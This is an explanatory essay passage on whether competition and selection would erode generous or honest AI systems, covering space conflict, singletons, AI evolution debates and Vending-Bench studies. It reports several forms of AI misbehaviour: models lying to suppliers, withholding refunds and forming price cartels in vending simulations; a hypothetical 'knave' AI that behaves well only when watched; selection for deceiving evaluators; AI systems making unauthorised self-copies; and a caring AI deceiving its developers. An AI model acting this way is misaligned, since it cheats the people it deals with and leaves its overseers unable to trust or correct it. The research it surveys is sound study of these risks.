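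The generous AI may need protection long before it controls a galaxy, because it and its rival would probably start on the same planet. Millidge expects the defender's advantage to be much smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. Military writers already disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in Earth's orbit. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that recent technology favours attackers. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this a misperception that drives states into wasteful arms races.

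Strong defences also don't secure resources that nobody holds yet. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, so the settlement race would decide most of the final shares. *How to make the future better* warns of a smaller version within the solar system. A country or company that grabbed unclaimed resources there might gain a billion times more energy than reaches Earth from the Sun, and could then dominate the others without fighting. If the generous AI held half of everything when settlement ended, it could keep it indefinitely, but if it had fallen behind because it was helping people in the meantime, it might never catch up.

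Another commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space conflict at about 80%, because whoever reached resources first could guard them easily. They also expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. That estimate makes sense if locusts take almost everything when attackers have the advantage and almost nothing otherwise. But locusts could also take unclaimed territory by settling it first, and the commenter acknowledged that a hurry to launch probes might favour the least cautious.

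Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are that defenders would win, and he would rather prepare for the possibility that they are wrong. If they are, a generous AI would have to devote much of its resources to weapons to keep up with rivals that enjoyed building them.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) expects attackers to have the advantage between star systems in the long run. Nuclear weapons could destroy a country that took centuries to build within an hour. The worst case would be vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. JordanStone gives a 50% chance that it is possible, and the commenter with the 80% estimate gave about a 40% chance that somebody could trigger it.

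These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody would gain resources from vacuum decay, so theft could be unprofitable even if destruction were easy. Most locusts would have no reason to trigger it, because it would destroy what they want to consume. JordanStone thinks someone trying to end suffering on an enormous scale would be the most likely to trigger it. A generous AI might therefore be safe from theft but still be destroyed by a desperate or misguided altruist.

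### What it could cost to limit competition

If one actor could destroy everyone, even a tiny risk would add up. Suppose there are a million inhabited star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting such a disaster. A disaster is then more likely than not within 700 years and about 99% likely within 5,000. JordanStone infers that a safe government would have to know every way of causing such a disaster, watch anybody who might be trying, and have the power to stop them, but admits that this amounts to describing God and sounds authoritarian.

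The calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If the yearly risk halved at the end of every century, the total chance of disaster would never exceed about 18%. Bostrom's plan to check colonists more strictly as technology improves would have this effect if it worked. It would need less constant surveillance but a great deal of control over what future minds could want.

A government with either kind of power could do terrible harm. When a country stagnates or adopts a ruinous policy, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run places. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would face none of these corrections. A good one might keep a variety of societies within its borders to make up for this.

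Forethought adds that people who seize total power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. They might also be very hard to remove. A ruler could have an AI enforce a fixed constitution, keep copies of that AI in many places, and use the original to check that later versions remained loyal. A ruler who was secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for the next twenty, and then for forty. The ruler might not need to suppress dissent, because new minds could approve of the regime from the start.

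The same methods could preserve a duty to help people, but only if the singleton adopted one. Eliminating rivals removes the pressure against giving but doesn't create a reason to give, so a selfish singleton could keep everything.

Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how bad the alternative is. Score the best possible future at 100 and a worthless one at 0. If an attempt to build a good singleton succeeds with probability p and otherwise produces a worthless future, it beats a competitive world with score v when:

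100p > v

If unrestrained locusts destroy only 20% of the future's value, v is 80, and the attempt to create a singleton needs more than an 80% chance of success. If competition leaves only 20% of that value, any chance above 20% is enough. If failure produces a tyranny cruel enough to score −100, the thresholds rise to 90% and 60%. So people who expect defenders to win in space have much less reason to risk trying to create a singleton.

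Lighter limits on competition would carry less risk. Carlsmith told ForeCast that the most pessimistic people see competition everywhere, among ideas and habits as well as countries, and that stopping it all would take "fractal totalitarianism". He points out that existing economies restrict a few kinds of competition, such as violence, and allow the rest. Outlawing theft and fraud and taxing rivals that give nothing might be enough for the generous AI to survive.

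But advocates of control tend to imagine the version they would choose, and Carlsmith notes that they may instead get incompetence, monopolies that keep newcomers out, or outright tyranny. Limiting competition would also put a civilisation at a disadvantage if it later met aliens who had no such limits. Carlsmith accepts that it would probably lose, but he guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

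### What a competitive world might still contain

Carlsmith thinks people may underestimate a world of locusts. Real locusts strip a field without planning ahead, but an agent that wanted to consume galaxies would need spaceships, advanced science and great intelligence. Such an agent might be conscious, if every mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious to some degree. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, since missiles, for example, aren't very beautiful. Competitors might still cooperate when it was useful, though he doubts this would extend to the weak, and they might remain as varied as the species in an ecosystem. He compares the result to nature, which some people admire and others find appalling, but he still thinks unlimited competition could turn out very badly.

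Some people would still prefer a world of many competing powers. One commenter doubted that people must freeze human values forever to keep everything of value from vanishing, and suggested aiming for far more competition than most find comfortable. An audience member argued that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has money. Two unconscious AI systems, one making paperclips and the other staples, could trade very profitably without benefiting anyone. He is also wary of relying on the success of liberal societies, which Millidge had cited, because they have competed for only a couple of hundred years.

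He also doesn't think that people should trust competition just because it produced them. He asks ForeCast's listeners to imagine a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which then eats the small one. The middle-sized fish can be glad that this happened and still have good reason not to create a big fish.

Yet Carlsmith doesn't want to stop the process altogether, because he thinks present moral views are incoherent and need to keep changing, partly through competition among ideas and ways of life. An order that had locked in the morality of 1700 would have preserved slavery. A singleton that required every AI to be generous, but locked in today's ideas about who deserves help, might never help beings whom later generations would have wanted to help.

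## Does selection act on what AI systems value?

Competition eliminates generosity only if generous systems spread less than others and their successors resemble them. The 1% gift calculation assumes both. Its generous AI keeps giving at the same rate for thousands of years, and only its share of resources changes. In practice, companies retrain their models and customers rewrite the instructions, so a model could stop giving and still sell well. Researchers disagree about whether these changes amount to natural selection and what kinds of AI system such selection would produce.

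### Three requirements

Hendrycks built his argument on the three conditions that selection requires: variation, inheritance and unequal propagation. Selection can therefore act on a value such as generosity only if AI systems differ in how generous they are, their successors resemble them in this respect, and the difference affects how widely they spread.

AI systems vary mainly by model, by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and by system prompt, the written instructions that a business gives a model before its customers use it. For example, a company could tell one copy to set aside 1% of its earnings for strangers and give another copy no such instruction. Otherwise, copies of the same model vary little because they share the same weights, the billions of numbers set in training.

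Inheritance can be close to perfect. Copied weights are identical to the originals, and a prompt stays the same until somebody edits it. A fine-tuned version keeps much of its parent's behaviour. But developers also imitate rival products that sell well, copying the features they think customers like, such as speed or a friendly manner. They would copy a rival's generosity only if they noticed it and wanted it.

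In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing weakens selection because it mixes lines of descent. Large redesigns also weaken selection. Evolution usually proceeds by small steps, since an animal's cells copy DNA with at most about one error per ten billion letters, but an AI model can differ from its predecessor in almost any respect.

Some AI models clearly spread more than others, since a few have vastly more users than the rest. But a model may spread because it is cheap or capable, and its generosity then spreads with it by luck. Selection acts on generosity only if being generous affects a model's price, quality or reputation, or if generosity tends to occur together with another trait that affects them.

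### A market in which agents went bankrupt

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small market that met all three conditions. Each run had 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency whether it was right or wrong. Agents started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model reworded the prompts, with no information about what the market rewarded.

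One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. A neutral condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
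| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The agents never learned the rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have adapted on purpose. In the market that charged for tokens, the average starting agent lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in its fifth round. An agent that wrote only 160 tokens would last until its seventeenth. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. Surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word."

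The rise in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant, but it may mean that the model tends to reword prompts in ways that encourage careful work. Selection made answers significantly more accurate in the market with fines than in the neutral condition, and significantly less accurate in the market with token charges. The researchers could not attribute the longer answers in the market with fines to selection.

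Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though no one paid agents to be wrong. It fell because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and writing had become expensive. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82.

Generosity could disappear in the same way. Suppose a considerate agent uses 50 tokens per task to think about who else its work might affect. If customers pay by the token, agents that skip this step will be cheaper and will spread, even if no customer objects to the step or knows about it. Selection could also favour generosity. If agents that think about other people also make fewer mistakes, and customers drop agents that make mistakes, both traits will spread. Links between traits can be hard to predict. Pilgrim and colleagues mention earlier research in which training a model to write insecure code made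 it misbehave much more broadly.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about values, because arithmetic problems gave the agents nobody to help or cheat. The model's weights also never changed, so an agent told to stay silent may have been just as disposed to kindness as one told to double-check its work. If an AI is generous only because its prompt tells it to be, selection among prompts could end that generosity, but generosity that comes from training might survive many changes of prompt. The market also had no customers who would stop buying wrong answers. A more direct test would be to tell some agents to donate part of their balance and record how long that instruction lasted.

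### Breeding and wild evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but they deny that this makes AI systems selfish. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave unequal numbers of puppies. Yet most breeds are gentle, because when dogs attack humans, people kill them or stop them from breeding. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. By this standard AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection.

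A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and domineering if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Boudry and Friederich's view of present systems, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic.

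This is reassuring about unscrupulous rivals, but much less so about generosity, because breeding can remove generosity as easily as aggression. A dog can be gentle with its owner's family without being generous to strangers, and customers may similarly prefer an obedient assistant that gives strangers nothing.

Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because passengers want to survive their flights. Nuclear power is a better comparison for an AI's unconditional gifts, because the recipients would not be paying customers. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) gives much of the credit for rising nuclear safety standards to public fear of radiation. Most of the frightened people were not buying reactors, but they could still press for strict rules. People who benefit from an AI's generosity could also press for laws that require it, even if they cannot pay for it.

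### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They fear that AI is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections to the comparison with breeding.

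One objection is that nobody is in charge of breeding AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, so users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce a single selfish type.

The three scientists also point out that people breed animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect how well people can control them, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer can only choose moves, while an AI agent can act on other computers. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI during which about 700 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company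 that hosts AI models.

The most important objection for generosity is that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may select for docility, and then a social media platform may select for whatever keeps users scrolling. Boudry accepts that this could do harm, as cigarettes do, but he blames human greed rather than blind evolution. That distinction doesn't matter to people who depend on an AI's gifts, because they would lose the gifts in either case.

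Boudry also published a short version of his case in the same journal. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue for precaution because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They say people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which may not reveal a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They don't think this copying is a result of evolution yet, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

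In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels. He adds that dog breeders judged by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But in their earlier paper, he and Friederich mentioned potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous, the kind of hidden fault that worries Müller and colleagues.

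In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Pilgrim and colleagues list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026) among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution, so Ramsey and Tao seem to share Hendrycks's alarm but not his explanation.

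Boudry and his three critics now agree that blind evolution would be dangerous and that governments should ban the release of self-replicating agents. They still disagree about how close such evolution is and how badly it would end. Boudry expects a long struggle like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A reader of his essay added that escaped systems might keep many of the traits bred into them, as feral dogs still tend to lick people rather than bite them.

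### Kind motives and good imitations

Some of Hendrycks's critics argue that caring about people could help an AI spread. Parents care about their children for the children's own sake, and this care also helps the parents' genes survive. Similarly, people may keep and copy AI systems that seem to care about human welfare and shut down those that don't, so an AI with altruistic motives could be fitter than a selfish one.

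A selfish AI could try to earn the same trust by behaving well whenever someone was watching. The philosopher David Hume described such a person, the "sensible knave", who generally follows the rules but breaks them when it is safe and profitable. Such an AI would have the same reputation as an honest one and would also keep whatever it gained by cheating.

Whether a knave can expect to profit from stealing depends on how much it can take and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose an AI expects to earn 100 units from continued use, and would lose all of this, along with the stolen goods, if caught. Stealing 1 unit is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 1%, but stealing 50 is worthwhile if the chance is below a third. A patient knave would therefore behave well for a long time and wait for a rare, large opportunity, which ordinary tests are unlikely to reproduce.

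Developers may be able to act before a selfish AI becomes capable of imitating a generous one. To keep up the imitation, the AI has to know that people are judging it, plan ahead and deceive them well. If selfish tendencies appear before these abilities do, developers can see the tendencies and select against them.

Boudry and Friederich add that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the story doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. Selection could create it only if AI systems became gradually more selfish over many generations without provoking an effective response from their developers. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution will create selfish AI systems, but it is less help if training produces one by accident, because selection could then preserve that selfishness.

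Selection can also favour deception without any selfish plan. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each successor gets. If deceiving the human evaluators raises a system's score, selection favours deception as well as real ability. For example, a system with 8 points of ability and 4 of deception would beat an honest one with 10 points of ability. Developers test models before releasing them, so a model that fools the testers can spread because of it, even if Boudry is right that deceiving people once it is in use has no effect on its future spread.

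Harris suggests rewarding systems for objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of relying on human judgement. Flattering the evaluators would then be useless, but kind systems would also lose the advantage of being trusted. Generosity would be in the same position as accuracy in the market that charged only for tokens.

A caring AI could also use some of the knave's methods. If it has no rule against lying, it might deceive its developers to stop a dangerous rival. This would make it more competitive without making it less generous. But it would no longer be honest, and people would have more trouble telling it apart from a selfish AI.

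### How well people must judge

Lo and Zhao calculate how good human judgement has to be for selection to favour AI systems that help people. In their model, a helpful system gives up a fraction c of the resources it could have used to copy itself. People reward some systems with extra resources worth a fraction B. They reward each helpful system with probability s and each self-directed one, which helps nobody, with probability 1 − s. Selection favours fully helpful systems if:

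(2s − 1)B ≥ c

If people cannot tell the two apart, their accuracy s is one half and the left side is zero, so a reward of any size has no effect. An AI that gives away 1% needs a reward of 5% if s is 60%, and 1.25% if s is 90%.

People can also favour helpful systems without rewarding them in normal times. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all, and people may be more willing to restore those that have helped. Helping then works like insurance for that family of models. The table uses Lo and Zhao's formula to show how accurate people must be for selection to favour any help, given a 2% chance of such a failure in each cycle of training and deployment.

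| What helping uses up | If AI cannot restore itself | If AI restores itself as well as people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of resources | 60% | 80% |
| 10% of resources | 86% | No accuracy is enough |

Judging AI systems is also a social dilemma. Lo and Zhao find that careful judges can become rarer. Harsher penalties can't replace careful judgement, because when judgement is imperfect, a severe penalty for being unhelpful can make faking or evasion a better strategy than helping.

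Whoever selects AI systems also has to want generosity. A customer might remove the 1% gift to save money, while the developer might keep it for publicity and a government might require it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be central, "absolute and complete". Whoever held that control could make every AI generous or none. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems could come to choose their own successors. A generous AI would then presumably choose generous ones, if it could recognise them.

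### How faithfully values are copied

Generosity can disappear even with no selection against it if successors don't inherit it. Harris expects that AI systems may design successors that have little in common with their parents after a single generation.

He uses an equation from the biologist George Price that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. Let z be the fraction of its output that a system gives away and z′ the fraction that its successors give away on average. Let f be the system's growth factor (1.1 for growth of 10%), and f̄ the average growth factor of the population. Then:

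change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

The covariance is negative if more generous systems grow more slowly. The second term is the average difference in generosity between systems and their successors, with more weight on systems that leave more successors.

Suppose there are many AI systems, and those that give away 1% of their output hold half of all resources. As in the original example, they grow by 9.9% a year and the rest grow by 10%. In the first year, selection reduces the average gift from 0.5% of output to 0.49977%. If developers also remove the giving habit from 1% of the generous systems that year, perhaps while tidying up their prompts, the average falls by a further 0.005 percentage points, about 22 times the fall caused by selection. At these rates, such careless changes alone would halve the average gift in 69 years, while selection alone would take about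 1,200.

Changes in copying can also restore generosity. If developers dropped the gift from 1% of the generous systems each year and added it to 1% of the others, the generous systems' share would settle at about 49% of all resources, even though they always grew more slowly than their rivals.

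## Do AI models with fewer scruples earn more?

Selection favours unscrupulous AI systems only if lying, cheating or stinginess brings them more resources. Since 2025, researchers have put AI models in charge of real and simulated small businesses and reported the models' earnings and behaviour. The results are less discouraging for an honest AI than the theory suggests, and in September 2026 the highest earner was a model that never lied.

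### A shopkeeper that gave things away

The first of these businesses was a shop in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, with a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

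Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the 25% employee discount, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

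Discounts like this use up profit quickly. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, a 25% discount lowers the price to $2.25 and cuts the profit by three quarters, from $1 to 25 cents. The 1% gift in earlier examples was much smaller.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too quick to grant requests. Claudius therefore gave the most to the people who pressed it hardest, many of whom were trying to trick it for fun. Some of its mistakes had nothing to do with kindness. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

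In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash, and credited the tools and procedures more. Employees had also grown tired of asking for deals. The shop's recovery is therefore not evidence that dishonesty is profitable, since the main change in Claudius was that it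 learned what its stock had cost.

### Competing machines on one street

Andon Labs also runs simulated vending businesses, in which models have more room to misbehave. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its location, finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance will count.

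In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each model's score is its own balance. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so the models often end up in price wars.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game in which AI models ran competing vending machines on a busy tourist street. The models knew that their competitors were also AI systems, but they all used human names, which hid which model ran which machine. They could report misconduct to a management address, but management always replied that it might or might not act, and it never acted.

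Both versions allow lies to suppliers and refusals to pay customers. Agreements with competitors are possible only in the Arena.

### The results of 2026

Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 when playing alone, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500, according to Futurism. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus promised a customer a refund and never paid it. At the end of the year, Opus listed avoiding refunds in its notes as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. According to Claude World, Opus also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been ordering from others. The supplier cut its prices by 40%.

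In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. When some competitors ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying refunds and quoting real prices to suppliers. Opus 4.7 lied and avoided refunds much as Opus 4.6 had. But Opus 4.7 did better when each model played alone, averaging $10,937 to GPT-5.5's $7,524.

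Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports no sign of the lies and power-seeking seen in earlier models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and once raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing with competitors to do so. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and earned less in the Arena, where it finished last of three models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games, in which Fable was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable also lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to control a competitor's prices by making it depend on Fable for stock.

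In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

In July, Claude Opus 5 led the solo ranking with $11,182. TechFeed reports that it came second in that month's Arena round with about $7,000, against $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Opus broke the most truces, with 11 across all runs compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games.

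GPT-5.6 Sol acted in bad faith in one game. Every model was buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email but decided not to report Sol. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and demanded that it fine or disqualify Opus.

Andon Labs tested three newer models in September. The table shows the average balances of models playing alone, taken from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and Andon Labs' earlier ranking.

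| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied about refunds, formed cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and competitors, refused most refunds |
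| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, formed cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

The two models with the best honesty records are at the top and bottom of this table. In the September Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and refused each time, but finished slightly ahead of Grok, which misbehaved in more ways.

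Opus 5.5 invented prices, like the dishonest seller in Carlsmith's example of how moral constraints could hold an AI back. It was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier matched the $1.00. To exclude honest mistakes, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

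A simulated year costs about $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and about $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Customers who care about cost might choose Sol, the less honest model, because it is cheaper to run, even though its lies didn't make it earn more than Astra.

Newer and more capable models don't always earn more either. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

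### Why these results don't isolate honesty

Opus 4.8 lied less than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but its failures were mostly unrelated to honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine nearly empty, and it refused to lower the price of a Coke that had stopped selling. It also paid suppliers about twice what Opus 4.7 did. Lying might explain some of that last difference, though an honest buyer can also bargain hard or look for a cheaper supplier.

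Opus 4.8 also had a memory problem. At its highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled the limited amount of text it could work with. It therefore had to condense its records more than twice as often, and Andon Labs thinks this made it forget useful information. With less reasoning, Opus 4.8 earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7, so a large part of the earnings gap came from a setting unrelated to scruples.

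Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 did not join cartels. Its solo balance was also $1,947 lower than Opus 5's, but the lack of cartels can't explain that difference because a model playing alone has no one to collude with.

The models also know, or suspect, that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were simulated. A model might refuse to cheat real people but be willing to cheat imaginary ones, much as an honest person can bluff at poker. Fable 5.2 instead became timid because it suspected it was being tested. In slides published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs acknowledges that models behave differently in simulations and suggests making simulations more realistic or testing models in real businesses. It has already put AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

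Even broken agreements are hard to interpret. A model that promises to keep prices high and then lowers them deceives its competitors but saves its customers money. An AI with good values would presumably refuse to join a price cartel at all, as Opus 5.5 did. The number of truces a model breaks is therefore some evidence of whether other AI systems can trust it, but weaker evidence of whether it is good for people.

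### How to measure the price of honesty

A better experiment would use the same model in every run. In half the runs, the model's instructions would include three extra rules: never state a price it knows is false, pay every valid refund, and keep lawful promises. In the other half, they would include extra instructions of the same length about something harmless, such as how to format notes, because longer instructions might change performance by themselves. Everything else would stay the same, including the suppliers, the weather and the amount of reasoning.

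Let U be the average final profit without the honesty rules and H the average profit with them. The price of honesty, as a fraction of profit, is then:

(U − H) / U

If the unconstrained model earned $10,000 and the constrained one $9,500, honesty would have cost 5% of earnings. A negative cost would mean that the constrained model earned more. The researchers would also have to check that the constrained model obeyed its rules and that the other one lied, since otherwise the difference in earnings wouldn't measure the effect of honesty.

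Six runs of each version would be far too few. Suppose final balances have a standard deviation of $2,000 from run to run. The experiment could then reliably detect only differences of about $3,200 or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $500 difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 250 runs of each version, which would cost about $52,000 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and over $400,000 with GPT-6 Astra.

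Separate runs could drop one rule at a time. Refusing refunds saved Opus 4.6 hundreds of dollars in a year when it earned about $8,000. If it saved $400, those savings were about 5% of its final balance. The lie about sodas saved Opus 5.5 up to 35 cents per soda, or 26% of what it had been paying, which could add up to more than the savings on refunds. An AI that gave up only the smaller of these tricks might earn almost as much.

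A small disadvantage would still matter if it lasted. If an AI and a competitor started with equal resources and honesty made the AI's grow 5% more slowly, the AI would hold about 18% of the combined total after the competitor's resources had doubled 44 times.

The same design could test generosity by comparing a version of the model that gives 1% of its profit to strangers with one that keeps it all. None of the Vending-Bench comparisons does this.

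### Rewarding whatever wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to a controlled comparison by training models to win over an audience and comparing them with the same models before training. Two small open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another language model played the audience and chose between competing messages. El and Zou trained the two models on the messages it chose.

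| Setting | Gain | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These increases are relative to each model's earlier behavior. For example, if 2% of posts contained disinformation before, a 188.6% increase would raise that to nearly 6%. Models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

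This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than the vending results that competition can produce dishonesty, because it rules out differences between companies' models. Nobody asked the models to lie, either. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) similarly argues that misconduct in the vending tests appears without anyone requesting it because a model that gets away with it keeps more money.

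But the 6.3% gain in sales doesn't show how much a seller would lose by being honest. Training may also have taught the models to write more clearly or to mention the features buyers like most, and an honest seller could do both. El and Zou could separate these effects by training another copy only on winning messages that contained no false claims. If that copy's sales rose by 5%, honesty would have reduced the gain by about one percentage point. If its sales didn't rise at all, the whole gain would have depended on deception.

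The simulated buyers also chose a product from its description and never used it, so they could not discover that a "waterproof" jacket leaked. Deception was therefore more profitable than it would be in a market where people return goods and warn their friends.

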